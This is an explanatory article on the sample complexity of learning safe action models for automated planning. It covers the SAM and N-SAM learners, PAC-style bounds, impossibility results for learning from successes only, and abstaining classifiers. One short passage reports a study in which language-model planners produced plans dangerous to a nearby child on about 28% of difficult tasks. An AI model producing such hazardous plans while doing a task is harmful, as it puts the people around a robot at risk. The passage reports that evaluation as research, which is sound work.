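# Sample Complexity and Practical Success in Learning Models with Safety Guarantees

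## What a safe learned model is and what a sample bound measures

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose a sequence of actions that leads from a present situation to a goal. A planner, the program that chooses the actions, uses an action model, which describes when an agent can take each action and what the action changes. Writing an action model by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, so since at least the 1990s researchers have built algorithms that learn one from records of earlier plans. Most of these algorithms return a model that is roughly right, but a few guarantee that whenever the learned model allows an action, the action is possible and has the result the model predicts.

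*Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) describes N-SAM, a learner of this strict kind for domains whose states include numbers as well as true-or-false facts. (A domain is one kind of world, with its own facts and actions.) The paper calls the number of examples N-SAM may need in the worst case intractable. It also reports that fewer than 60 recorded plans were enough to solve most problems in every benchmark domain except Rovers, where the share solved reached 38%.

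These statements do not conflict, because a worst-case count applies to the least favourable case the theory allows, while a benchmark is one particular case. The count also does not measure how often the learned model's plans go wrong. As long as its assumptions hold, N-SAM is safe even with too few examples, but it solves few problems.

### Why anyone would learn without failures

Programs often learn how to act by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the best-known form, a program acts, observes the outcome and adjusts, and a failed action is more data. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers settings where trial and error is unacceptable. Its example is a team of nano-bots sent into a patient's body to find a target and deliver a drug. If their plan fails, the disease remains uncured, and the bots probably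 lack the computing power to work out a new plan on the spot.

All the learning then has to happen beforehand, from plans that succeeded, perhaps under a human operator's control. The learner cannot try an action to find out whether it works, and its records contain no failures. Because it is not allowed to fail, it has to assume the worst about anything those records leave open. Stern and Juba contrast their method with earlier work by Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman, whose learner makes optimistic guesses about preconditions because a failure would at least expose a mistake in the model. The usual safety measure in reinforcement learning is not enough either. It caps the expected cost, which, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning and planning for robots, guarantees nothing about any single run.

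### A truck, a package and three locations

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes a small delivery world with one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. In planning, a state is a complete description of the world at one moment. One state of this world includes the facts that the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the package is not on the truck. Each entry in a state is a literal, which is a true-or-false fact or its negation. Three actions change the state.

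| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move the truck from X to Y | truck at X | truck at Y; truck no longer at X |
| Load the package at X | truck at X; package at X | package on truck; package no longer at X |
| Unload the package at X | truck at X; package on truck | package at X; package no longer on truck |

A precondition is something that must be true of a state before the truck can move, load or unload in it. An effect is what the action changes. The table is a lifted model because X and Y stand for any location, so one rule for moving covers every pair of locations. A model without parameters needs a separate rule for each pair, such as A to B.

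A planning problem specifies a starting state and a goal. For example, the truck starts at A, the package starts at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. One plan is to move to B, load, move to C and unload. Running a plan produces a trajectory, which is the ordered record of states and actions. This one has five states with four actions between them. A learner's only evidence about the contents of the table comes from trajectories like this.

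### Two ways for a learned model to fall short

Let R be the real action model and L the learned one. In the definition that Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, use, L is safe if the following holds for every state s and every action a:

allows(L, a, s) → allows(R, a, s) and next(L, a, s) = next(R, a, s)

If the learned model allows an action in a state, the real model also allows it there, and both models give the same next state.

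The guarantee about single actions extends to whole plans. The planner starts from the true initial state. L allows its first action, so the action is possible and leads to the state L predicts. The planner therefore checks its second action against a true state as well, and the same reasoning applies to each later action until the goal. The argument depends on both parts of the definition, because if L allowed only possible actions but mispredicted a single result, the planner would check every later action against a state that never occurs.

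L must never allow anything that is impossible in reality, but it may rule out things that are possible. A learned model therefore carries two separate risks. The safety risk is that the planner produces a plan that fails partway or misses its goal. The completeness risk is that the planner finds no plan for a solvable problem.

PlanMiner, a learner without a safety guarantee, illustrates the safety risk. In Farmland, a benchmark domain about moving workers between farms, the real model requires at least one worker at the farm of departure. Mordoch and colleagues found that PlanMiner missed this precondition, so a planner using its model could try to move a worker from an empty farm. After 80 trajectories, the action was impossible in 43% of the test cases where PlanMiner's model allowed it.

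The completeness risk appears when Stern and Juba's learner receives only the delivery trajectory described above. The learner works without parameters, so it treats moving the truck from A to B as a separate action. The package was at B the only time this move occurred, so the learner allows the move only when the package is at B. This condition is unnecessary, but the trajectory doesn't rule it out, so a learner that must not be wrong has to keep it. If the package is at C and the goal is to get the truck from A to B, the planner finds no plan, although that single move would be enough. More trajectories that include this move with the package elsewhere remove the condition.

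A model learned from no trajectories contains no actions. It meets the definition of safety because it never wrongly allows an action, but it solves only problems whose goal already holds at the start. Rivest and Sloan (1988) faced the same difficulty in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, which concerns programs that classify cases as "yes" or "no" and may also answer "I don't know". They called a learner reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong yes or a wrong no, and noted that a learner can achieve this by looking at no examples and producing a program that always answers "I don't know". They therefore also required the learner to be useful, meaning that with high probability its program answers "I don't know" only rarely. Completeness is the corresponding requirement for action models.

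### What ε and δ stand for

A model can be more or less complete, and probability is used to measure how complete it is. For example, a firm might receive delivery orders at random, some kinds daily and others once a year. The frequencies of these orders define a probability distribution over problems. The learner receives trajectories for orders drawn from this distribution, and the model it returns must work for new orders drawn from the same distribution. The learner is given no information about the distribution itself.

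It would be unreasonable to require a plan for every new order, since some may be unlike any of the examples. The parameter ε is therefore the tolerated share of new problems that have a solution in reality but none under the learned model. The examples themselves may also happen to be too unusual for any learner to learn much from, and δ is the tolerated chance of that. Suppose that both are 5%. If many firms with the same mix of orders each collected their own examples and learned their own model, at least 95% of them would end up with a model that solves at least 95% of new solvable orders. Sample complexity is the number of trajectories a learner needs to reach a chosen ε and δ.

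Some arithmetic shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the learned model still contains one superfluous precondition, and suppose that 5% of orders would expose it, because their trajectories include the action without that condition. The learner drops the condition at the first such trajectory. The chance that m trajectories include none is 0.95 to the power m, which falls below 5% at m = 59. A real learner starts with many superfluous preconditions, and a bound has to cover every combination that might survive, so the total is larger. Juba and colleagues work it out for the delivery world: 324 trajectories for ε = δ = 5%. (They count two kinds of fact, the truck's location and whether the package is on board. Adding the package's own location, which the table above also needs, brings their formula to 412.)

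Yet they also give three short trajectories, eight actions in all, from which their learner recovers the real model of this same world. They chose those three to be informative, whereas the bound of 324 has to allow for unlucky draws under any mix of orders.

That last requirement makes it a worst-case bound, because it must hold for every distribution of problems and every real action model in the class under study. Stern and Juba stress that their distribution is arbitrary. The trajectories may come from a sophisticated planner, a human expert, or an adversary who picks them to be unhelpful. The number of trajectories the learner needs depends heavily on this distribution. If every order were a copy of the one above, a single trajectory would give a model that solves all future orders, even though the model would keep its superfluous preconditions. An adversary would instead split a little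 more than ε of the probability among many rare kinds of order, each needing its own example, so that the learner has to wait for most of them to appear.

N-SAM's intractable worst case assumes that an adversary chooses the mix of problems and the preconditions. Its benchmark results come from the mix that the problem generators produced, so they are good evidence about that mix and weaker evidence about any other.

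### The bound concerns completeness only

Juba and colleagues prove safety and completeness in separate theorems. The safety theorem doesn't depend on the number of trajectories, ε or δ. The sample bound appears only in the completeness theorem, where it limits the chance that a new solvable problem has no plan under the learned model. With probability at most δ, the model solves fewer problems than the theorem guarantees, but it is still safe. More data usually reduces mistakes in machine learning, but here it reduces the number of solvable problems for which the model has no plan.

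The safety proof applies only if, among other conditions, the records are accurate and complete, actions have fixed outcomes, and the real preconditions have the form the learner assumes. If any of these conditions fails, collecting more trajectories may not help.

Completeness is relative to the mix of problems, so a firm whose orders shift from parcels at B to parcels at C may find that its model yields no plan for half of them. The definition of safety covers every state, common or rare, so the safety guarantee still holds after the shift as long as the truck works the same way.

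A plan from a safe model is certain to work, but a refusal may mean either that the problem has no solution or only that the model is too strict. Stern and Juba give the probabilities needed to calculate how often strictness is the cause. If 90% of incoming problems are solvable and the model refuses 5% of those, then it refuses 4.5% of all problems by mistake and another 10% because they are unsolvable, so about 31% of its refusals are mistaken.

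*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), the founding paper of this branch of learning theory, already made the one-sided demand. It required a learned rule that never answers yes when it should not (a false positive) and wrongly answers no on at most a small share of the true cases. The ban on false positives covered every case, however rare, though Valiant allowed the learner a small chance of producing a rule that failed these requirements, including the ban. A single parameter h bounded both ε and δ, each being at most 1/h. Valiant ruled out false positives because the classes of rules in the paper happened to be learnable without them, and expected that errors on both sides might be worth allowing elsewhere. In safe planning, by contrast, the main aim is to avoid false positives.

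### Safe does not mean harmless

A safe action model guarantees that plans run as predicted, but not that the predicted result is good. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of a robot that has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Putting the knife on the table or in a drawer achieves the goal, and an action model can describe both plans with complete accuracy, but only the drawer keeps the knife out of the child's reach.

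Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models as planners and gave them the correct preconditions and effects for every task, so errors in a learned action model could not affect the results. The best planner, the November 2025 version of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of 1,044 difficult tasks, but it produced a dangerous plan on about 28% of the 1,044.

They define danger by adding a counter to the state. Certain actions raise the counter under certain conditions, such as when a child is near the table. They call a plan safe only if it reaches its goal with the counter at zero, which is a more demanding use of the word. The same counter could in principle extend the guarantee of a safe action model to harm. If the recorded states included the counter and the goal required it to be zero, any plan from the model would avoid the listed dangers. This would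 require someone to list the dangers first and the trajectories to record them.

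## The tractable case: preconditions that are lists of true-or-false facts

In the simplest class of action models, every precondition is a literal, and an action is possible exactly when all its preconditions hold. This rules out either-or conditions, numerical thresholds and effects that occur only sometimes. The delivery world and many standard test domains in automated planning belong to this class. For these models, the number of trajectories a safe learner needs grows only in proportion to model size, even in the worst case.

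Stern and Juba published such a learner in 2017 for models without parameters. In 2021 Juba and colleagues extended it to lifted models under the name Safe Action Model (SAM) learning.

### Three rules and a strict starting point

The learner cuts each trajectory into transitions. A transition consists of the state before an action, the action itself, and the state after it. Three rules connect a transition to the unknown real model:

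- Not a precondition: a literal that was false before the action cannot be one of its preconditions, because the action succeeded without it.
- Not an effect: a literal that is false after the action cannot be one of its effects.
- Must be an effect: a literal that was false before the action and true after it must be an effect, because only actions change the state.

A model that obeys these rules for every recorded transition is consistent with the data. Many models are usually consistent, and some of them are dangerous. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model with the right effects and no preconditions. No record of successful plans can contradict it, yet a planner that used it could try to unload a package that is not on the truck.

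SAM therefore starts from the strictest model, in which every action has every literal as a precondition and has no effects. These preconditions include both "truck at A" and "truck not at A", so no state satisfies them. For each transition, the learner deletes preconditions under the "not a precondition" rule and adds effects under the "must be an effect" rule. It never needs the "not an effect" rule, because the list of effects starts empty and grows only by literals that the action made true in an observed transition.

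The order of the transitions does not affect the result. An action's final preconditions are the literals that were true before every recorded use of it, and its final effects are the literals it made true at least once. Xuemei Wang in the 1990s, and later Walsh and Littman, had already observed that transitions limit the possible preconditions and effects in this way. Stern and Juba always chose the most cautious model, with as many preconditions and as few effects as the data allow.

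### One move of the truck, seen three times

The delivery world has seven facts. Three are for the truck's location (A, B or C), and four are for the package's (A, B, C or on the truck). With their negations, these make 14 literals. The table tracks the parameter-free learner over three observations of the truck moving from A to B, with the package in a different place each time.

| Transition | Preconditions left | Effects |
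|---|---|---|
| None yet | all 14 literals | none |
| Package at B | truck at A, not at B, not at C; package at B, not at A, not at C, not on truck | truck at B; truck not at A |
| Package on the truck | truck at A, not at B, not at C; package not at A, not at C | unchanged |
| Package at A | truck at A, not at B, not at C; package not at C | unchanged |

The first transition reveals both effects and halves the list of preconditions. Each later transition removes only the conditions it violates. A fourth move, with the package at C, would remove the last condition about the package.

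More trajectories would never remove the conditions "truck not at B" and "truck not at C", since a truck at A is never anywhere else. The real model does not list these conditions. In *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, Stern, Lamanna and colleagues use such cases to argue against judging a learned model by how closely its text matches a reference model. Extra preconditions like these are harmless because they only exclude states that never occur, whereas a single missing effect can leave many problems unsolved.

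The pace also depends on how the records describe the world. Stern and Juba treat the truck's location as one variable with three possible values, and the package's location as another with four. This notation has no "not at A" or "not at C" conditions, so the first two transitions in the table are enough to remove every condition about the package.

### Why the learned model is safe

Throughout learning, the learned preconditions include all the real ones. The learner starts with every literal and removes one only after the action has succeeded while that literal was false. The learned effects are all real, because the learner adds a literal only after the action has made it true.

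When the learned model allows an action in some state, all the learned preconditions hold there, so all the real ones do too, and the action is possible. The predicted result will not be wrong because the learner missed one of the action's effects. The learner misses an effect only if that literal was already true before every recorded use of the action. Otherwise the literal would have switched from false to true, and the learner would have added it. Such a literal is still on the list of preconditions, so it is already true in the present state and the missed effect changes nothing.

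For example, suppose that moving the truck also switches on its headlights, but the headlights were already on before every recorded move. The learned model lacks this effect, but it allows a move only when the headlights are already on, so its prediction is still correct.

### No stricter than it has to be

A safe model can be needlessly strict. For example, a model with no actions is safe but allows no useful plans. Juba and colleagues prove that SAM's model is not needlessly strict, because no model that the trajectories can prove safe allows more plans. For example, the condition "package not at C" in the last row of the table was true before every recorded move from A to B, so it may be a real precondition. A learner that dropped it would be assuming, without evidence from the trajectories, that the move also works when the package is at C.

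The result covers only models that one "can prove safe", because the real model is safe by definition and usually allows more than SAM's model does. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, make this precise by requiring that whatever a learned model allows be correct under every model consistent with the data, since any of these might be the real one. The best model that meets this requirement is the strictest consistent one, and it allows exactly the transitions that all the consistent models share. Half of the proof is that the strictest model is itself consistent with the data, so any transition it rules out is not shared by all the consistent models.

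Aineto and Scala also let the learner see failed actions. When preconditions are plain lists of literals, these failures don't improve the safe model. An action fails only where one of its real preconditions is false, and the strictest model already forbids the action there because it includes all the real preconditions.

Failures do help with a second, optimistic model, which allows an action whenever at least one consistent model does. If a problem has no plan under the optimistic model, it has no solution in reality. A planner with both models can therefore sometimes distinguish an unsolvable problem from one that the safe model is too strict to solve. The two models become more alike as failures and successes accumulate, and once they are identical, they must both be the real model.

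### How the bound follows

The sample bound depends on how often a learned model blocks a trajectory, meaning that it forbids at least one of the trajectory's actions. Juba and colleagues call a model adequate if it blocks a randomly drawn trajectory with probability at most ε.

Consider one particular model that is not adequate. SAM can return it only if it blocks none of the m recorded trajectories, because any blocked trajectory would have made SAM delete the precondition responsible. The model escapes each trajectory with probability at most 1 − ε, so its chance of surviving all of them is at most

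(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

The next step is to count the models that SAM might return. For each action, list the facts that could appear in its preconditions, and let N be the total over all actions. The preconditions of an action can contain a given fact, its negation or neither, which gives 3^N possible sets of preconditions. The same three options exist for the effects, so there are 3^L models in all, with L = 2N. (L is also the number of literals, since every fact has one negation.)

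The chance that at least one inadequate model survives is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. This step is called a union bound. The sum must not exceed δ:

3^L · e^(−εm) ≤ δ

Solving for m gives the number of trajectories that is always enough:

m ≥ (L ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of candidate models grows exponentially with L, but each candidate's chance of survival shrinks exponentially with m, so m has to grow only linearly with L. At ε = 5%, raising L by one triples the number of candidates and adds 22 trajectories to the bound.

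For L = 100 and ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives 20 × (109.9 + 3.0), or 2,258 trajectories after rounding up. Doubling L to 200 raises this to 4,455. Increasing confidence by lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% adds only 78 trajectories, whereas halving ε doubles the total.

Whether a model blocks a trajectory depends only on its preconditions, so the count can leave out possible effects. That would lower the constant, cutting the 2,258 trajectories to roughly 1,160, but the growth would still be linear.

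The last step is to show that an adequate model solves most problems. Each new problem comes with a plan that solves it in reality, and the pair is drawn from the same distribution as the examples. With probability at least 1 − ε, an adequate model allows every action in that plan. Because the model is safe, it also predicts the correct state after each action, so the plan reaches the goal under the learned model too. Given enough time, the planner can therefore find this plan or another.

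If the trajectories come from a planning program that gives up on some solvable problems, this guarantee covers only problems that the program could have solved, as Stern and Juba point out. The learner may still solve others, but that is not guaranteed.

SAM learns preconditions in almost the same way as Valiant's 1984 elimination algorithm, which also starts with every literal and removes those that a positive example contradicts. Juba and colleagues note that the method extends to lists of either-or conditions, as long as each condition contains at most k literals. The learner then starts with a list of every such condition, which makes the list much longer and raises the main term of the bound to the kth power.

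### From separate actions to rules with parameters

The 2017 learner works with grounded actions, which name particular objects, so nothing that it finds out about moving from A to B carries over to moving from B to C. The bound of Stern and Juba therefore depends on the number of grounded actions |A|, along with the number of state variables |X| and the largest number of values d that a variable can take:

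m ≥ (2 ln d) · (|A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

The logarithmic term covers the risk that a useful action never appears in the records.

With three locations, the delivery world has 12 grounded actions: six moves, three loads and three unloads. It has two variables, and the package's location takes up to four values. For ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives about 7,260 trajectories. With ten locations there are 110 grounded actions, and the number of trajectories rises to about 149,000. An eleventh location would add actions that the learned model does not contain.

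SAM avoids this growth by learning one rule for all moves. When the truck drives from A to B, SAM rewrites "truck at A" as "truck at X" and "truck at B" as "truck at Y", and it does the same for every other move. This translation is unambiguous only if each object fills a single parameter of the action. The rule for moving has no parameter for the package, so SAM ignores facts about the package, assuming that the real preconditions of moving don't mention it either.

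Moving has two facts left, truck at X and truck at Y. Loading and unloading each have three: truck at X, package at X and package on truck. That makes N = 8 and L = 16, which gives the earlier figure of 412 trajectories. This figure doesn't depend on the number of locations in the world.

L does increase with the number of parameters. An action with n parameters of the right type can fill the k places of a fact in n^k ways. For an action with four such parameters, a fact that relates two objects adds 16 entries to N.

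SAM learns all three rules of the delivery world from the four transitions of the single delivery that left the grounded learner with a needless condition on the package's location. The only superfluous preconditions it keeps are harmless ones such as "truck not at Y". A grounded learner has to see every separate action at least once before it can use them all. Juba and colleagues put the minimum at ten transitions for this world, counting four moves rather than six.

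### Twelve competition domains

Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. The domains include Blocks, where a robot hand stacks blocks, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They chose only domains in which each object fills a single parameter of an action.

For each domain, the researchers generated problems of several sizes with the competition's generators. They produced the trajectories by solving these problems with the planner Madagascar, which had the real model. They then gave SAM the transitions one at a time, stopped when the learned model was equivalent to the real one, and counted how many transitions and trajectories SAM had used. They did the same with FAMA, a learner that guarantees consistency with the data but not safety.

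SAM found the real model from one trajectory in eleven of the domains and from two in the twelfth, Parking. These numbers were the same at every problem size. FAMA also recovered every model, but it needed up to four trajectories and never needed fewer transitions than SAM. The table gives the largest problem size tested in six of the domains.

| Domain and size | SAM: trajectories | SAM: transitions | FAMA: trajectories | FAMA: transitions |
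|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-puzzle, 24 tiles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hanoi, 6 disks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Floortile, 5 × 4 grid, 2 robots | 1 | 16 | 2 | 52 |
| Transport, 4 trucks, 15 packages, 30 locations | 1 | 24 | 1 | 30 |
| Blocks, 14 blocks | 1 | 42 | 2 | 72 |
| Parking, 8 curbs, 14 cars | 2 | 72 | 3 | 98 |

The Transport problems involve up to 3,600 grounded actions. A learner without parameters would have to see each of them, but SAM needed only 24 transitions. In some domains the number of transitions rises with problem size, for example from 13 with seven blocks to 42 with fourteen. This is probably because plans for larger problems are longer, so the last informative action comes later.

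The stopping rule requires knowing the real model, which nobody does in a real application, so a user of SAM could not have told after one trajectory that learning was finished. The rule does not overstate SAM's performance, however, because once SAM has found a correct model, further accurate data never change it. FAMA, by contrast, may add wrong preconditions or drop right ones as it processes more transitions. A more serious limitation is that the researchers report a single count for each problem size and do not indicate how much it would vary between random draws.

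Aineto and Scala saw the same rapid learning in experiments on four competition domains, two of which were not among the twelve. They collected transitions from 20 random problems per domain and found that plans after the second problem added no new kinds of successful transition. To make the task harder, they added superfluous parameters to the actions, which enlarged the set of possible preconditions and produced 10 to 30 times as many distinct transitions.

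The bound is far above these numbers even in this easy class. Blocks has five kinds of fact (one block on another, a block on the table, a block with nothing on it, a block in the hand, and an empty hand) and four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack). Counting all the ways to fill the facts with the actions' parameters gives N = 32 and L = 64. For ε = δ = 5%, the bound is then 1,467 trajectories, whereas SAM needed one. Part of the gap arises because the bound is a worst case over all mixes of problems. The two figures also measure different things. The bound is the number of trajectories that gives 95% confidence of solving 95% of problems, while the experimental figure is the number needed to recover the model exactly in a single run.

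## Why safety can make learning impossible: only successes are seen

Preconditions often involve numbers. A truck may need enough spare capacity for a package's weight before loading it, or enough fuel for the distance to the next town. Lists of true-or-false facts cannot express such conditions. When a learner must consider them, the modest sample bounds for lists of facts may no longer hold, and for some simple families of numerical conditions no number of examples is enough.

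The problem is that the records contain no failures. A learner sees only weights that the truck could carry, so the data don't show where the limit is. Learning theorists call this learning from positive examples. Mordoch and colleagues used it in the paper that introduced N-SAM to determine which preconditions a safe learner could possibly learn.

### From action models to positive examples

In their definition, the real condition c is a yes-or-no rule from a family that the learner knows. The examples come at random from a distribution P that contains only cases c allows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a rule h that meets two requirements:

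- No false positives: h allows nothing that c rules out.
- Accuracy: h allows a new example from P with probability at least 1 − ε.

The rule h can have any form and need not belong to the same family as c.

Mordoch and colleagues prove that anyone with a safe learner of action models could use it to learn from positive examples, with the same number of examples. If learning from positive examples is impossible for some family, safe learning of preconditions from that family is therefore impossible too. The proof turns one problem into the other:

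1. Build a planning domain with a single action. Each state consists of a case x and one extra fact t, which is true or false.
2. Turn each example x into a trajectory with one step. Before the action t is false, afterwards t is true, and x stays the same. The goal is for t to be true.
3. Give these trajectories to the safe learner. They fit a real model in which c is the action's precondition and making t true is its only effect.
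4. Take the precondition that the learner returns, set t to false in it, and use the result as h.

If h allowed a case that c rules out, the learned model would allow an impossible action and so would not be safe. Completeness ensures that h is accurate. Every new problem starts with t false, so any plan that reaches the goal has to use the action. The learned model solves at least 1 − ε of new problems, so h must allow at least 1 − ε of new examples. Without the extra fact t, this step would fail, because the goal might already hold at the start and a model with no actions would then solve the problem.

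### Points on a circle

A linear inequality in two variables is a condition of the form ax + by ≤ k. On a graph, its boundary is a straight line, and the action is possible on one side of it. Mordoch and colleagues state that no safe learner can learn this family of conditions, and credit the result to Goldberg's doctoral thesis, *PAC-Learning Geometrical Figures* (1992). The result follows from a general criterion in the thesis, but a picture is enough to prove it.

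Suppose the examples fall evenly around a circle and the action is possible at every point on it. After m examples, the learner has seen m points, with gaps between them. For any point p in a gap, a straight line that passes just inside the circle at p cuts off a short arc containing p and none of the observed points. The inequality with this line as its boundary allows every observed state and rules out p. Since this inequality belongs to the family, it could be the real precondition, so a safe learner has to forbid the action at p.

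The same argument applies to every other unseen point. After a million examples, the learned precondition allows only those million points on the circle. It can also allow the inside of the polygon with those points as corners, but no problem ever starts there. The next example will almost certainly fall on an unseen point, so the model solves essentially none of the new problems.

A learner can't exploit the definition's tolerance for failure with probability δ by guessing. Goldberg's proof uses a finite set of points, and a variant of it shows why. Suppose a million points are spaced evenly around the circle, and the real inequality rules out one of them, chosen at random. The learner receives 1,000 examples drawn from the others. To reach ε = 5%, it has to allow about 95% of the points it has not seen. The examples don't indicate which unseen point is forbidden, so the learner wrongly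 allows that point with probability of about 95%. A larger sample helps only when its size approaches the number of points, and an adversary can put any number of points on the circle.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes does not have this difficulty with straight lines. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) quotes a standard bound by which fewer than 2,000 examples of successes and failures are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution.

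### The family is unlearnable, not the inequality

As Goldberg stresses, learnability is a property of a family of conditions, not of a single one. In a longer follow-up paper, Mordoch and colleagues give x ≤ y as an example of an inequality that no safe learner can learn, which is wrong if taken literally. A learner that always returned x ≤ y would need no data, and would be safe and complete whenever that was the real precondition. The inequality is hard to learn only when the learner must also allow for all the other lines that fit the same data.

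Knowledge that shrinks the family can therefore make the problem easy. Suppose an engineer knows that loading depends on the package's weight minus the truck's spare capacity, but not how large that difference can be. If the records include the difference as a variable, the precondition is a single upper limit on it. The learner sets the limit at the largest difference that has worked so far. It misses more than 5% of new cases only if no example fell in the top 5% of differences, so 59 examples are again enough for 95% confidence.

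A family with few unknowns can still be unlearnable from successes. Suppose a robot arm reaches exactly one metre from its base, and the learner doesn't know the two coordinates of the base. By Goldberg's criterion, this family of discs is unlearnable from successes. The examples could lie on a smaller circle, entirely within reach. For any unseen point on that circle, some position of the base would put that point and its closest neighbours out of reach while keeping the rest of the circle within reach. If the arm instead covered a square of known size with sides parallel to the axes, the family would be learnable.

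### Light or slow

Mordoch and colleagues credit a second impossibility result to Kivinen's *Learning reliably and with one-sided error* (1995). It concerns preconditions made of two one-variable inequalities joined by "or". Their follow-up paper illustrates it with "x + 3y < 7 or 7x − 5y > 13", but both inequalities have two variables, so the example is not a precondition of this kind.

For example, suppose a truck can cross a bridge if it weighs at most 20 tonnes or drives at no more than 40 km/h, so only trucks that exceed both limits fail. Suppose also that heavier trucks drive more slowly, and that the recorded crossings lie on a straight line from 10 tonnes at 60 km/h, through 20 tonnes at 40 km/h, to 30 tonnes at 20 km/h. Every truck on this line meets at least one of the limits, so it can cross.

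The learner doesn't know the limits of 20 and 40. If it has not yet seen a truck of 25 tonnes at 30 km/h, the real condition might be "at most 24.9 tonnes or at most 29.9 km/h". On the line of crossings, that condition rules out only trucks between 24.9 and 25.05 tonnes. Limits even closer to the unseen truck's weight and speed would make this range small enough to fit into any gap in the data, so a safe learner again has to forbid every crossing it has not seen.

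The two inequalities may also involve the same variable. A machine might run safely at speeds below a or above b but shake itself apart at speeds between them. This dangerous range could be narrow enough to fit between any two observed speeds.

### Boxes, which a safe learner can learn

The difficulty goes away if "and" replaces "or". A precondition such as "fuel at least 10 and weight at most 500" limits each variable separately, so its graph is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Mordoch and colleagues call such boxes the strongest class known to be learnable from positive examples.

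The learner returns the smallest box that contains all the examples. Each limit of this box is the most extreme value observed so far. The real box also contains all the examples, so it contains the learned box, which makes the learned precondition safe.

To see how many examples are enough, let d be the number of variables, which gives the box 2d sides. Along the inside of each side of the real box, mark a strip just wide enough to hold a share ε/(2d) of the probability. If at least one example falls in every strip, the learned box reaches into all of them. The part of the real box that it misses then lies within the strips, which together hold no more than ε. The chance that all m examples miss a given strip is

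(1 − ε/(2d))^m ≤ e^(−εm/(2d))

With 2d strips, the chance that the examples miss at least one of them is at most 2d times as large. Keeping this below δ gives

m ≥ (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ)

For three variables and ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives 120 × ln 120, or 575 examples. Ten variables require 2,397 and twenty require 5,348, so the number grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. (In a domain with several actions, the total number of sides over all the actions takes the place of 2d.)

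With two variables, 351 examples on the circle are enough for the box learner to allow at least 95% of the circle, with 95% confidence. From the same data, a learner that has to consider every straight line allows only those 351 points on the circle. The box learner allows more because it assumes more about the boundary. If the real boundary is a slanted line, the corners of the learner's box may contain states in which the action fails, and its model is no longer safe.

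### How many examples can be indispensable

Both learners allow only what every hypothesis that fits the data allows, the same rule Aineto and Scala apply to whole action models. B. K. Natarajan had already stated this rule for learning from positive examples, where the learner outputs the intersection of all these hypotheses. If the hypotheses are boxes, the intersection is the smallest box around the examples. If they are convex regions with straight sides, it is the polygon whose corners are the outermost examples.

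Natarajan also defined a measure, d⁺, of how much this rule can generalise. Suppose some rule in the family allows every case in a set. A case in the set is indispensable if another rule allows all the others but not that one, because a learner that had seen only the others would have to forbid it. The measure d⁺ is the size of the largest such set in which every case is indispensable.

| Family of preconditions | d⁺ | Learnable from successes |
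|---|---|---|
| Lists of literals over n facts (n at least 3) | n | yes |
| Boxes in d variables | 2d | yes |
| Squares of fixed size, parallel to the axes | 4 | yes |
| Discs of fixed radius | infinite | no |
| Linear inequalities in two variables | infinite | no |
| Two one-variable inequalities joined by "or" | infinite | no |

Suppose we draw m + 1 examples, hold back one at random, and train the learner on the other m. The learner refuses the held-back example only if it was indispensable, and at most d⁺ of the m + 1 examples can be indispensable. The chance of refusing a new example is therefore at most d⁺/(m + 1) on average. For boxes in three variables, this bound is 6/(m + 1), which falls to 5% at m = 119. The figure of 575 is larger because it is the number of examples that guarantees the 5% with 95% confidence instead of on average. On the circle, every example is indispensable,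 so the learner always refuses the held-back one.

Goldberg proves that a learner that may return any rule can learn from positive examples exactly when d⁺ is finite. Natarajan had already proved that a learner that must return a rule from the original family can do so exactly when d⁺ is finite and, for any set of positive examples, the family has a smallest rule that contains it, as the family of boxes does.

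### Whether failures would help

Goldberg describes one family for which a few recorded failures solve the problem, the unbroken arcs of a circle. An everyday example is a loading bay that opens for one continuous stretch of each day, possibly past midnight. If the learner knows only times at which the bay was open, the closed period could lie in any gap between them, so it can't allow any new time. After a single failed visit, the learner knows which gap contains the closed period and can allow every time outside that gap.

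In the worst case, failures can't help the learner more than this. Goldberg points out that if a family requires two different failures, an adversary can make every failure the same one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that a ban on errors can make a straight boundary impossible to learn, even when the learner sees plenty of failures. They study classifiers that may abstain but must never err. In their example, two arcs bulge towards each other, with a straight boundary somewhere between them. All successes lie on one arc and all failures on the other. For any unseen point on either arc, some line fits all the examples but puts that point on the wrong side, so the classifier has to abstain on every new point.

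### Learners that answer "I don't know"

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a classifier that answers only when all the rules that fit its examples agree. They prove that no classifier guaranteed never to err can answer in more cases, because any of the rules that fit could be the correct one.

They also put a price on unanimity. For a finite family of F rules, the classifier abstains with probability at most

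(F · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The bound for an ordinary learner, which picks any one rule that fits, has ln F in place of F · ln 2. With 1,000 rules and both tolerances at 5%, it needs 199 examples, while the abstaining learner needs 13,923. The ordinary learner only has to eliminate rules that are often wrong, but the abstaining learner is also affected by rules that are almost always right, because 1,000 rules that each go wrong in a different rare case can together force it to abstain often. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a family of rules for which growth in proportion to F is unavoidable, so it is not a weakness of their proof.

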